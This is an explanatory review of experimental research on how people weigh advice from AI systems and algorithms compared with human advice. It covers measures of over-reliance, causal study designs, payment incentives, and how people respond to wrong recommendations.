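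The automation and advice traditions count over-reliance differently, and they also use different denominators. For the handler, the first approach gives 14/20, or 70 percent, and the second gives 4/10, or 40 percent. The appendix to the review by Raees and Papangelis divides those same 4 answers by all 30 initial disagreements, which gives 13 percent. Readers should check the appendix's formulas before using them, because it prints the weight of advice with the numerator and denominator swapped. Over-reliance figures from two papers may differ only because the papers define the measure differently, so readers should check the denominators before comparing them.

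The studies are more alike in how they were run. In 20 of the 22, participants gave a first answer before seeing the advice, in at least some of the experiments. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) and other newer work still use the relative measures, which require that first answer. Twenty studies used lay participants, mostly crowd workers, and about 45 percent set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Seven simulated the AI. A crowd worker judging hotel reviews has little experience to check the AI's answer against and little to lose by being wrong, so these rates may not reliably predict how an experienced claims handler behaves.

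### What a count of switches leaves out

The program agreed with 70 of the handler's first answers. None of these measures would show whether that agreement made the handler more confident in those answers, though added confidence could affect whether the handler orders an investigation or simply pays the claim.

Measures that count only right and wrong answers also cannot record when a person would have admitted to not knowing. In an experiment reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice admitted this less often and were more confident, but less accurate.

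Advice can also change the confidence of people who reject it. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment with 440 people that Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld published in the journal Decision Support Systems in August 2026. After a short conversation with another person, each participant decided how much money to give that person and predicted how much they would receive in return. Participants then rated their confidence, saw an estimate labelled as coming from an AI, and made a final prediction. The researchers, not an AI, had produced the estimate, and they always set it above or below the participant's own prediction.

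Salvador reports that confidence fell after the advice, and fell more among people who rejected the recommendation. A count of switches would show no effect on those people. But the experiment had no group without advice, so some of the fall could have come from thinking about the same question twice.

Confidence also helped explain who adjusted their predictions toward the advice. Among participants whose confidence was a good guide to their accuracy, 48 percent of those with low confidence did so, compared with 14 percent of those with high confidence, according to Salvador. Confidence made less difference among participants for whom it was a poor guide to accuracy.

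*Algorithm Aversion*, an earlier conference paper by the same researchers (Soleimanof and Neufeld, 2025), also found that AI advice can lower confidence. But *The Effect of AI Advice on Human Confidence in Decision-Making*, an image classification experiment with 458 people and a comparison group that received no advice, suggested that advice can make people overconfident. Showing people how certain the AI was made them less overconfident. The results may differ because the advice in the money experiment always contradicted the participant, whereas an image classifier will often agree with the person using it.

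A change in confidence may also affect later cases. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites earlier research showing that people who are confident in their own abilities are less likely to ask for advice. If the program makes a handler less confident on one claim, the handler might therefore rely on it more for the next, and a case-by-case count would not show that link.

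Committing to a first answer may also make people less willing to change it, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this partly explains the low relative AI reliance in their experiment. They describe their measures as an approximation of real behaviour. As one alternative, they suggest collecting answers from people who work without advice and using them to build a model that predicts what each person would have answered alone. This avoids disturbing the decision, but the first answer is then an estimate.

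## How can a study show that the recommendation caused the change?

A handler's first answer is only a stand-in for a decision that nobody observes. Statisticians describe the problem by giving each claim two potential decisions. D(shown) is the decision the handler makes with the program's recommendation on screen, and D(hidden) is the decision the same handler would make on the same claim without it. The shift is the average difference over all claims:

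shift = average of [D(shown) − D(hidden)]

For each claim, a study can observe the decision made with the recommendation or the decision made without it, but not both. If researchers choose at random which claims come with a recommendation, the two sets of claims will be alike on average, and the difference between the average decisions in the two sets estimates the shift.

Suppose an insurer does this and records D as 1 when the handler's decision matches the program's and 0 when it doesn't. The program also runs on the claims where handlers can't see its output, so the insurer can measure agreement on those claims too. Decisions match on 80 percent of the claims where handlers see the recommendation and on 70 percent of the others. The recommendations therefore raised agreement by 10 percentage points.

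Those 10 points are a net figure. Out of every 100 claims, the recommendations may have moved handlers toward the program's answer on 10, or toward it on 14 and away from it on 4. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) sorts people's responses by what they would do after a "yes", a "no" or no recommendation. Some people ignore the recommendation and some comply with it. There are also two odder types: people who do the opposite of whatever the machine recommends, and people who drop their own choice as soon as any recommendation appears. If the odder types don't exist, the 10 points come entirely from people who complied. In that case, the program and the handler would have disagreed on 30 percent of decisions, and the recommendations changed a third of those.

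The result also depends on what D measures. If the program turns ten approvals into rejections and ten rejections into approvals, the approval rate stays the same, but the decisions on 20 more claims match the program's recommendations.

### Any recommendation, or this one?

Researchers can hide the recommendation from some people to test the effect of receiving one at all. They can instead show everyone a recommendation and randomise its content to test the effect of receiving one recommendation rather than another.

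The pension experiment in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* took this second form. After choosing their own portfolios, 400 South Korean employees saw either an aggressive or a conservative recommendation. On a scale where the conservative recommendation is 0 and the aggressive one is 1, the final portfolios of people who saw the aggressive recommendation averaged 0.37 higher than those of people who saw the conservative one (95 percent interval, 0.30 to 0.43). But because everyone received a recommendation, the comparison would not detect an increase in risk-taking that both versions caused equally.

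The same subtraction removes changes that people would have made anyway. Suppose two groups of sales managers both start at 200 units on average. One group sees a forecast of 300 and the other a forecast of 250, and everyone moves 0.4 of the way toward the forecast they see. Everyone also remembers a large order and adds 15 units, so the groups end at averages of 255 and 235. The usual formula gives weights of 0.55 and 0.70, both too high. Dividing the 20-unit difference between the final averages by the 50-unit difference between the forecasts gives the correct weight of 0.4.

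Other experiments keep the advice identical and change only its label. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) asked people to estimate the size of crowds in photographs. They then showed them an estimate labeled as coming from either an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or the average guess of 5,000 people. Any difference in how far the groups moved must come from the label, but the comparison can't show how far either group would have moved with no advice. In the first two of the three experiments, the advice was always the correct number, so anyone who counted again more carefully would have moved toward it anyway. That could inflate the weight of advice under both labels, but it wouldn't explain a difference between them.

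### Asking twice

A sequential design uses each person's first answer in place of D(hidden), so it shows who changed their answer and by how much. But people may revise their answers spontaneously, as when the sales managers remembered an order, and this can distort the measured shift. Commitment to the first answer can shrink the shift. Researchers can measure spontaneous revision with a control group that answers twice without seeing a recommendation.

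In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants judged from a photograph whether a person was over 21, then saw a prediction from an "AI Assistant". The answer slider had no preset value, to limit anchoring (the tendency to stay close to a number already seen). This keeps the slider's starting position from influencing the first answer, but participants can still anchor on that answer later.

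Participants may also try to do what they think the researcher wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. Asking the same question again right after a recommendation appears is a strong hint that the researcher expects a change.

People also learn over a series of cases, so their first answers may stop being independent of the machine. In the first experiment by Bogert and colleagues, the two groups were about equally confident and fast on the first question, before anyone had received advice. Over all the questions, people whose advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm were more confident in their initial guesses and spent less time on each problem. The advice had apparently affected the initial guesses, which were supposed to serve as a baseline.

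Researchers can avoid this by collecting all the first answers before showing any advice, as Yaniv did with historical dates. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar plan for an experiment on re-arrest, in which participants judge 20 cases alone and then the same 20 with an AI. But the longer gap may increase spontaneous revision, because people have time to forget the reasons for their first answers.

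In a concurrent design with an unassisted control group, participants answer each case only once. Comparing the groups gives the average shift, but not the weight of advice, switch fraction or relative reliance, which all require an initial answer before the advice. Some experiments therefore use several groups. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), a study of risk predictions by 1,096 online workers, included one group that received no advice and another that updated its predictions after receiving advice.

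### The re-arrest experiment

In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) tested whether the order matters. They recruited 531 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read short descriptions of 40 offenders sentenced in Pennsylvania. For each offender, they estimated the probability of re-arrest within three years and gave a yes-or-no prediction.

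Participants first practiced on 14 cases, with feedback but without the statistical tool. For the next 25 cases, they received risk estimates from the tool, which was right about two-thirds of the time. The researchers randomly assigned 260 people to see the tool's estimate together with the case description. The other 271 answered first, then saw the estimate and could revise their answer. Only the revised answers counted toward this second group's bonus, but the researchers didn't tell the group this because they wanted equal effort on both answers.

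| | Average distance from the tool's risk estimate | Yes-or-no answers matching the tool's |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential group, before seeing the tool | 18.8 points | 61.7% |
| Sequential group, after seeing the tool | 13.3 points | 65.4% |
| Concurrent group | 16.1 points | 65.4% |

The sequential group ended up closer to the tool's number than the concurrent group did, the opposite of what we would expect if people anchor on a machine's number. Because the assignment was random, the sequential group's first answers can also serve as a control for the concurrent group. By that comparison, showing the tool from the start brought estimates 2.7 points closer to its number, while the sequential group moved 5.5 points closer, about twice as far, with the same tool and the same kind of participant.

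Both figures have weaknesses. The sequential group had seen the tool on earlier cases, so its first answers were not entirely unassisted. Since no group answered twice without the tool, some of the 5.5 points could come from changes people would have made anyway on a second look.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people who had already given their own answer felt freer to accept the tool's answer. The concurrent group may have felt they had to differ from the tool to prove they weren't just copying it, a demand effect that would reduce the shift. Alternatively, the sequential group may have come to trust the tool more after noticing how often it agreed with them, although a similar share of each group said they trusted it (79 percent of the sequential group and 77 percent of the concurrent group).

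The order made no difference to the yes-or-no answers. Both groups agreed with the tool 65.4 percent of the time, only 3.7 points more than the sequential group did before seeing it. But the sequential group's risk estimates moved an average of 37 percent of the way toward the tool's, so the yes-or-no answers alone would understate its influence.

The small rise is the net result of switches in both directions. Participants in the sequential group changed their yes-or-no answer in 10.2 percent of cases, so about 7 percent must have switched toward the tool's answer and 3 percent away from it. Some of those who switched away may have thought they were following the tool. It displayed only a percentage, and the researchers treated anything below 50 as a "no". Participants often used a lower cutoff, predicting re-arrest in 26 percent of the cases where their own estimate was below 50, so they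 may have taken a tool estimate of 45 percent as a reason to answer "yes".

### Trials at work

An employer can randomly choose, case by case, whether to show a recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a trial that did this with a pretrial risk score. This design captures real decisions by experienced people. But simply comparing decisions made with and without a recommendation assumes that seeing one on one case doesn't affect the decision on the next.

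Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, explain why a trial's result may not hold once a court uses the tool in every case. Judges may follow a tool more if they see it regularly, and less if it labels more people high-risk than they can deal with or after they see it make mistakes. In their simplest model, a judge follows the tool only if it has appeared in more than a certain share of past cases. Suppose that share is 60 percent and the trial displays the tool in every second case. The judge never follows it, so the trial finds no effect. If the court then displays it in every case, the judge always follows it.

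Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, most of them medical, dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They define four effects, which an example with claims handlers can illustrate:

| Recommendations on earlier claims | Recommendation on this claim | Agreement with the program |
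|---|---|---|
| Never | Hidden | 70% |
| Never | Shown | 78% |
| Always | Shown | 85% |
| Always | Hidden | 73% |

- The immediate effect is the response to a first recommendation, 78 − 70 = 8 points.
- The habituation effect is what regular use adds, 85 − 78 = 7 points.
- The global effect compares constant use with no use, 85 − 70 = 15 points.
- The skilling effect is what remains when the recommendations stop, 73 − 70 = 3 points.

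Wang and Baiocchi apply these definitions to outcomes, where a negative skilling effect means that people decide worse alone than they would have if they had never had the machine's help. When the measure is agreement instead, the 3 points mean that handlers' own judgments have moved closer to the program's recommendations.

Now suppose the insurer shows recommendations on a random half of the claims, and the carry-over is half as large as under full use. Agreement would be 81.5 percent on claims with a recommendation and 71.5 percent on those without. The insurer would measure a 10-point increase, although full use would produce a 15-point increase.

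The insurer could avoid this by randomising handlers instead of claims, with some always seeing recommendations and others never seeing them. That would measure the global effect but not separate its parts. Wang and Baiocchi therefore propose a "stepped double wedge", which adds groups that start or stop receiving recommendations on different dates. Handlers who have just started show the immediate effect, and those who have just stopped show the skilling effect. The estimate of the global effect is noisier, however, because fewer handlers contribute to it.

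A score threshold can sometimes substitute for randomisation. Suppose a program marks claims "investigate" when their fraud score is 70 or more. Claims scoring 69 and 71 should be much alike, so if handlers investigate 30 percent of claims just below the threshold and 42 percent just above it, the label probably caused the 12-point difference. This reasoning fails if another rule also takes effect at 70, or if staff can adjust a claim's details to push its score over the threshold. The result also applies only to claims near the threshold, and it measures the effect of changing the label, not the effect of using the program at all.

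Even a well-run trial measures responses to only one system. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a "hire" recommendation means less if the algorithm recommends hiring nearly everyone. People may also infer something when a system makes no recommendation, so that case is not the same as having no system. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of algorithm-assisted college advising, warns that people's reliance on a tool could change after a trial if false alarms increase.

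### Paying the participants

Laboratory participants don't face the consequences of a bad decision, so researchers often pay them for accuracy. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that such payments can themselves encourage over-reliance. In their model, a person can accept the AI's answer for nothing or make an effort to solve the problem. Someone who cares only about the payoff accepts when

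P(AI right) ≥ P(person right) − effort cost / (reward + penalty)

Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and the effort of solving a problem feels as bad as losing 0.6 pence. The last term is then 0.1, so a person who would be right 80 percent of the time alone should accept the answer of any AI that is right at least 70 percent of the time. Tripling the reward raises that threshold to about 77 percent. An experiment with small rewards may therefore find heavy reliance among people who know they could be more accurate on their own.

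The researchers tested this with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and chose to accept the answer or solve the problem themselves. The three groups had different payment schemes with the same maximum payout:

| Payment for a right answer | AI's answer accepted | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
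| 6p | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| 3p, plus 3p if the participant solved it | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| 3p, plus 6p if the participant solved it and the AI's confidence was low | 19.9% | 65.3% |

The payment scheme cut measured reliance by as much as three-quarters, while accuracy barely changed. Part of that drop was illusory, because some participants chose "solve" and then entered the AI's answer to collect the bonus. Participants' own "solutions" matched the AI's answer 17.3 percent of the time with no bonus, 45.4 percent with the bonus on every image and 31.8 percent with the targeted bonus. Some of these people had no doubt worked out the same answer, but others told Holstein and colleagues that they had copied it for the money.

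Payment can also change how much a recommendation appears to harm accuracy. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, monetary stakes made answers more accurate when AI advice was available, apparently because people relied on it less, but made no difference when it wasn't.

Researchers rarely explain how they decided what to pay participants. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions by crowd workers, people who do small online tasks for pay. In 47 of the studies, the researchers reported both a base payment and a bonus. Most gave no reason for the amounts.

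### Simulated machines and crowd workers

In some laboratory studies, researchers make up some or all of the AI's advice, which lets them control exactly when it is wrong. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), an experiment on anchoring, the researchers chose eight cases that the AI had predicted correctly and that participants knew enough to judge, then showed participants the opposite prediction. This makes it easy to see whether people can move away from bad advice. But a real system's mistakes may fall on cases that also confuse people, so participants may catch invented errors more easily than real ones.

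Crowd workers make large randomised experiments affordable, but many give the task little attention. About 900 of the 1,438 people who tried the re-arrest survey failed an attention check. Those who passed spent a median of 10 seconds on each assessment, though the main results held after Fogliato and colleagues removed the quickest answers.

Predicting re-arrest is only part of deciding a sentence, so using judges instead of crowd workers would not fully solve the problem. In the Pennsylvania data, judges incarcerated 68 percent of offenders charged with drug felonies but 21 percent of those charged with drug misdemeanours. The two groups had almost the same re-arrest rates, 47 and 45 percent. Judges were evidently weighing the seriousness of the crime, so a tool could change their estimates of risk without changing many sentences.

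## Do people move further toward machine advice than toward human advice?

Researchers who pooled 129 data sets from judge-advisor experiments, with 17,296 participants in all, found that people moved an average of 39 percent of the way toward the advice. How far they moved depended on how the experimenters described the advisor. Participants moved 32 percent of the way toward advisors who sounded poor, such as novices, 37 percent toward those with a neutral description, such as "another participant", and 48 percent toward those who sounded good, such as experts. The participants' age and gender made no measurable difference.

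These averages are probably a little high, because statistical checks suggested that some studies that found low weights were never published, and researchers often record a move away from the advice as zero. Many of the comparisons are also across different experiments, so the descriptions of the advisor may not explain the whole gap. Still, the 11-point gap between a neutral advisor and a good one is a useful comparison for machine advice. If people expect a machine to be good at a task, calling the advisor a machine might move them about as far as calling a person an expert.

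### Aversion and appreciation

Researchers long assumed that people would move less toward advice labelled as coming from a machine. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl described how sceptical experts were when told that a simple statistical formula could predict better than they did. Logg and colleagues argue that anecdotes like this became widely accepted as evidence decades before anyone tested the idea.

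In an influential paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), participants chose between an algorithm's forecast and a human one, either their own or another participant's. Those who had first seen the algorithm perform, mistakes included, chose it less often than those who hadn't seen its performance, although it was more accurate on average than a single person. They were more tolerant of human mistakes than of the algorithm's. Participants who hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes either preferred it or were indifferent, yet later papers often cite the study as proof that people avoid algorithms in general.

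Logg and colleagues measured how far people move toward advice when they know nothing about the advisor's record. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds, and guessed again. The estimate was one pound below his actual weight. Half the participants read that it came from an algorithm, and half read that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both labels were true, because taking an average is a simple algorithm.

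The next two experiments used the same approach with tasks that depend more on taste. In one, 215 people forecast the positions of ten songs on the Billboard Hot 100, an American music chart. In the other, 286 people read a description of a person and predicted how attractive and funny that person would find someone in a photograph, and how much they would enjoy a dinner date.

| Task | Weight of advice, labelled "algorithm" | Weight of advice, labelled as other people's |
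|---|---|---|
| A person's weight | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Song rankings | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The gaps of 12 to 16 points are about as large as the gap between a neutral human advisor and a good one. They also surprised specialists. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers, recruited mainly through a mailing list for the study of judgement and decision making, to predict the matchmaking result. On average, the researchers expected people to give 14 points more weight to advice labelled as human.

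The two papers conflict less than their reputations suggest, because one measured which forecast people chose and the other measured how much weight they gave to advice. The sales manager who moved from 200 units to 240 gave the program's forecast of 300 a weight of 0.4. If the company allowed only the two original figures, the manager would choose 200, because it is closer to 240. An experiment on choices would record that as a rejection of the algorithm. But if the same manager gave a colleague's forecast of 300 a weight of only 0.3, an experiment on weights would record algorithm appreciation.

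When people choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, their attachment to their own judgement also affects the choice. Logg and colleagues tested this with one of Dietvorst's tasks, ranking American states by their number of departing airline passengers. The 403 participants had no information about past performance, and chose whose estimate would determine their bonus before making their own. Eighty-eight percent chose the algorithm when the alternative was another participant's estimate, compared with 66 percent when the alternative was their own. Participants were about equally confident in the algorithm in both cases, but they were more confident in themselves than in another participant. Some apparent aversion to machines is therefore probably a preference for one's own opinion.

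In another experiment, participants still preferred the algorithm when offered both advisors at once, with 39 of 52 choosing its advice over that of one other participant. Participants who received only the algorithm's advice gave it a weight of 0.50, while those who received only the other participant's advice gave it 0.35.

People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still give it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice was one earlier participant's guess, and the algorithm's advice was based on the guesses of 314 earlier participants. People gave the human advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34. Under the usual assumptions about independent errors, the best weights are about 0.5 for the human advice and almost 1 for the algorithm's. By that standard, people underused both, and they underused the algorithm's advice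 much more.

### Harder questions and experienced forecasters

The crowd-counting experiments by Bogert and colleagues were a harder test for the machine because their human source was a crowd of 5,000, which sounds more authoritative than one stranger. In the first experiment, labeling the advice as coming from an algorithm still raised the weight of advice by about 11 points on easy photographs, and by nearly 4 points more on hard ones.

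In the second experiment, each participant saw both labels, on different photographs. The label no longer made a reliable difference on easy photographs, but its extra effect on hard ones was again nearly 4 points. Bogert and colleagues conclude that people rely more on algorithms than on crowds as a task becomes harder. The pattern appeared in all three of their experiments, but difficulty had a much larger effect. In the first experiment, people gave the crowd about 13 points more weight on hard photographs than on easy ones, and gave the algorithm about 17 points more. A designer who knows only that users find a task difficult should therefore expect them to rely more on advice from both people and algorithms.

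In the third experiment, half of the advice was twice the correct number. This reduced the weight people gave to advice labeled as the crowd's by 11 points, and to advice labeled as the algorithm's by more than 14. The larger drop for the algorithm fits Dietvorst's work, but the difference was smaller than the gap that had favored the algorithm, so people still seem to have given its bad advice at least as much weight as the crowd's. Dietvorst's participants may have reacted more strongly because they had seen a record of past performance before deciding whether to use the algorithm at all.

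Most of these participants were laypeople. Logg and colleagues also recruited 70 professionals in American national security and compared them with 301 online workers. Both groups guessed the weight of the man in the photograph and estimated the chances that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of that year, and that Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. The online workers again gave more weight to an algorithm than to people, while the professionals gave little weight to either.

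Logg and colleagues report that this made the professionals less accurate, since online workers with algorithmic advice forecast better than they did. That conclusion rests on three events, and the advice about them was poor overall. The researchers used the Brier score, which measures forecasting error from 0 (perfect) to 2. The advice gave the sanctions a 12 percent chance, but they happened two days before the deadline, so it scored 1.55 on that question. It scored 0.08 on Tesla and 0.42 on Britain, for an average of 0.68. Answering "50 percent" every time would have scored 0.5. On other questions, the professionals' caution might have reduced their accuracy more, or improved it.

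The finding about how much advice they took is firmer, although the two groups also differed in age, sex and the prize on offer. It suggests that companies shouldn't assume their own analysts will respond to machine advice as online workers do. The professionals gave machine advice little weight, but this isn't evidence of algorithm aversion as researchers usually define it, because they discounted human advice as well.

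### ChatGPT, students and linguists

Participants who are told only that advice comes from an "algorithm" have to guess what it is like. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, Fu and Hanaki (2024) tested ChatGPT, which many participants already knew. At the University of Osaka, 87 students read 30 Japanese news articles and estimated what percentage of each text a human had written. People had written ten of the articles, and GPT-2, an early language model, had generated another ten. The other ten began with human text and ended with text from GPT-2.

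After each first estimate, 45 of the students saw an answer from ChatGPT running GPT-4, and the other 42 saw another student's first estimate. Both groups then answered again, with their first estimate and the advice marked on the slider.

The students relied more on ChatGPT than on each other. Fu and Hanaki scored each answer as 100 minus its distance from the true percentage. Students who saw ChatGPT's advice improved from 70.3 to 73.4 on average, and those who saw other students' advice improved from 71.3 to 72.7. ChatGPT's advice scored 72.1 and the students' advice scored 71.9. Answering "50 percent" for every article would have scored 60.3.

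Fu and Hanaki showed students each source's real answers, whereas Logg and colleagues gave both groups the same numbers. The difference in reliance may therefore partly reflect the content of the advice. Students were more likely to use advice that was far from their own estimate, but when they did, they moved a smaller share of the way. If ChatGPT's answers tended to be nearer to or further from students' estimates than other students' answers were, the weights could differ even without the labels. The design shows more realistically what happens when people consult ChatGPT, but it is a weaker test of the label's effect.

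A later experiment added advice from linguists. Students relied on the linguists more than on their peers. They gave the linguists' advice less weight than ChatGPT's had received in the main experiment, but more than ChatGPT's received in the additional one. Fu and Hanaki attribute this to changing beliefs about whether AI can detect AI-written text. Whatever the reason, the weight people give "ChatGPT" in one year may not reliably predict the weight they give it in another, and the same applies to the "algorithm" in an older experiment.

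The answer also depends on who the human advisor is. Fu and Hanaki report that Larkin and colleagues (2022) found that people in medicine and finance updated their decisions more after recommendations from human experts than from AI, though the size of the difference varied. They also cite Zheng and colleagues (2025), who compared AI with human peers on numerical estimates and found no consistent tendency to rely more on the AI. Evidence that people move further toward AI advice than toward advice from strangers or fellow students therefore doesn't imply that they would move further toward AI advice than toward a specialist's.

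### Investors who say they want a human

The psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes studied whether people who prefer human advice take less advice from a machine. Their 2026 paper in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* reports three investment experiments with more than 1,250 people. *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"), a Russian news article by Antipov (2026), describes the procedure. Participants first said whether they would rather get financial advice from a human or an AI, and most chose the human. They then studied investment options and made a provisional decision, with real money at stake. Each participant then received a recommendation from a human or an AI, with the source chosen at random, and could change the amount invested.

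According to Antipov, participants took the AI's advice into account about as much as the human's in all three experiments. In the one experiment that also measured trust, people who trusted AI less were more likely to want a human advisor, but they were no less responsive to the AI's recommendations. The experiments did not test whether the recommendations were profitable.

Musso and Kappes (2023) presented two earlier experiments in which people received advice over many rounds, one with 138 people over 32 rounds and the other with 578 over 26. These are probably two of the three in the 2026 paper. A finding of "about as much" is informative only if the experiments were large enough to detect a difference, which can be roughly checked from the sample sizes. If individual weights varied as much as in Logg's photograph task, with a standard deviation of about 0.36, and half the participants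 received each kind of advice, the smaller experiment would have a 95 percent margin of error of about 12 points in either direction, almost enough to hide a gap like the ones Logg found. The larger one would have a margin of about 6 points. Averaging each person's responses over many rounds should narrow both margins, so a 15-point advantage for either source would probably have shown up.

Strong preferences may be an exception. Musso's *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (2024) reports two experiments with 716 people, the same total as in the earlier presentation. The overall result was the same, but people with strong preferences integrated advice better when it came from the source they preferred. Most people's mild preference for a human may therefore predict their behaviour poorly, but a firm refusal to deal with AI could still affect how someone uses its advice.

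In three experiments with 1,176 people, participants followed investment recommendations from ChatGPT more often than those from a financial professional (Merkle, 2025, *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*). The equal influence that Musso and Kappes found may therefore not hold for every kind of financial advice.

Stated attitudes vary between studies. *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?* (Verdickt, 2024) reports that investors prefer human expertise for stock market predictions. But in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, 189 people rated algorithmic advisors higher than human experts, averaging 4.79 versus 4.44 for trust and 4.63 versus 4.12 for intention to rely on the advice. These intentions were questionnaire answers, and the Musso and Kappes experiments give reason to doubt that they would carry over to an investment.

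### When attitudes predict behaviour

According to Antipov, Musso and Kappes suggest that people can dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with the quality of a particular recommendation. An investor might worry about the effect of AI on jobs but, after seeing its advice on a fund, judge that advice on its merits and find it sensible.

The Osaka experiment fits this explanation. Fu and Hanaki asked students which source would give more accurate answers in this particular task, a narrower question than the one about financial advisors, and found that students relied more on the source they chose. Unlike a general liking for human contact, a belief about accuracy gives people a reason to move further toward the advice. In the main experiment, students answered the question after finishing the task, so their experience of the advice could have shaped their belief. Fu and Hanaki later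 moved the question to the start and found no significant change in the answers.

A company that wants to predict how staff will use a forecasting program will therefore probably learn much more by asking how accurately they think it predicts next month's sales than by asking how they feel about AI. It should still observe what staff do, since someone may think the program is accurate and still be reluctant to give up their own forecast.

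A preference for humans can matter a great deal when people choose whose advice to get. Customers who dislike AI may never open an automated investment service, so its recommendations never influence them. An employee whose software displays a forecast beside every order has no such choice, so experiments that assign the advisor at random are the better guide to how that employee will respond.

Measuring whether people follow advice can also give a different result from measuring how much weight they give it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that separates bystanders, who evaluate advice without acting on it, from decision makers, who must choose whether to follow it. It reports a strong "human superiority effect" among decision makers. The weight experiments therefore do not prove that people now favour machines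 everywhere. But a yes-or-no measure would miss anyone who moved partway, as the sales manager did.

Field evidence from a bank also favours human involvement. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports a study at a large European savings bank, where customers received investment advice from either an AI alone or an AI and a human banker who had the final say. Customers were more likely to align their final investments with the advice when a banker was involved, and the banker's involvement did not make the advice worse. Because the customers were making real investments, the result is more relevant to banking than results from guessing tasks based on photographs. However, no customers received advice from a human alone, so the study shows only the effect of adding a banker to an AI.

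*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) found that people in conversations argued less with a partner they believed to be an AI, and were persuaded more, even though an AI wrote the replies either way. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports that a chatbot steered people's choice between two index funds more effectively than paid human advisors did.

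The experiments by Logg and by Bogert give the most direct comparison of the labels alone, because only the stated source of the advice changed. Laypeople in those experiments usually moved further toward the algorithm, by as much as 16 points, but the difference could disappear on easy photographs. The difference between a weight in the Osaka experiment and one in Logg's does not measure the effect of ChatGPT's name, because the tasks, the advice and the human advisors also changed. An employer could measure the label's effect on its own staff by collecting matching forecasts that a program and a colleague had produced independently, then labeling each "program" or "colleague" at random, so that either label would be true, as it was for the 163 pounds.

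## What happens when the recommendation is wrong or biased?

When advice is correct, as it was in two of the crowd-counting experiments, people may move toward it just by thinking again. Wrong advice is a better test of influence because careful thought should lead people away from it. If they still end up at the machine's wrong answer, the recommendation is the most likely reason.

Some people would have made the same mistake without the AI, however. Relative self-reliance excludes them by counting only people whose first answer was right. Asking open questions also helps. Hardly anyone guessing which car a film character drives would come up with "a 2007 Fiat 500" on their own, so people who write that almost certainly took it from the AI.

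### False alarms and missed problems

Skitka counted two kinds of error in the flight simulator. A person makes a commission error by acting on a machine's false alarm, and an omission error by missing a real problem that the machine failed to flag.

Suppose an insurer's program screens 1,000 claims, of which 50 are fraudulent. It flags 40 of the frauds, along with 20 genuine claims:

| Type of claim | Number | Handler refuses, without the program | Handler refuses, with the program |
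|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent, flagged | 40 | 24 | 36 |
| Fraudulent, not flagged | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Genuine, flagged | 20 | 2 | 9 |

The handler refuses nine genuine claims that the program flagged, but would have refused two of them anyway, so the false alarms account for seven. The handler also misses eight of the ten unflagged frauds, but would have missed four of them without the program. With the program, the handler still catches 38 frauds instead of 30.

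Omission errors are harder to notice than false alarms. A false alarm gives the handler a particular claim to check. An unflagged fraud sits among 930 genuine claims that the program also didn't flag, so the handler will find it only by continuing to search without a prompt, which is the work the program was supposed to save. An insurer that reviews only the flagged claims won't find these errors either.

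Most experiments on AI advice show a recommendation for every case, so they can measure only commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice. Skitka's simulator study is still unusual in having also measured omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system didn't flag it.

### Six questions about films

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people in five experiments the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose these details because people seldom write about them online, so a language model trained mostly on online text is likely to invent an answer. As intended, the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

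Participants typed their own answers and could always decline. The researchers counted blanks, random typing and statements such as "I don't know" as declining, but counted a hesitant "green?" as an answer.

In the first experiment, 314 people either worked alone or could send each question to the AI. Those working alone declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, and those with access to the AI declined 6 percent. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 new people and a fixed set of wrong answers that the model had produced earlier. This time, those working alone declined 44 percent and those with access declined 3 percent.

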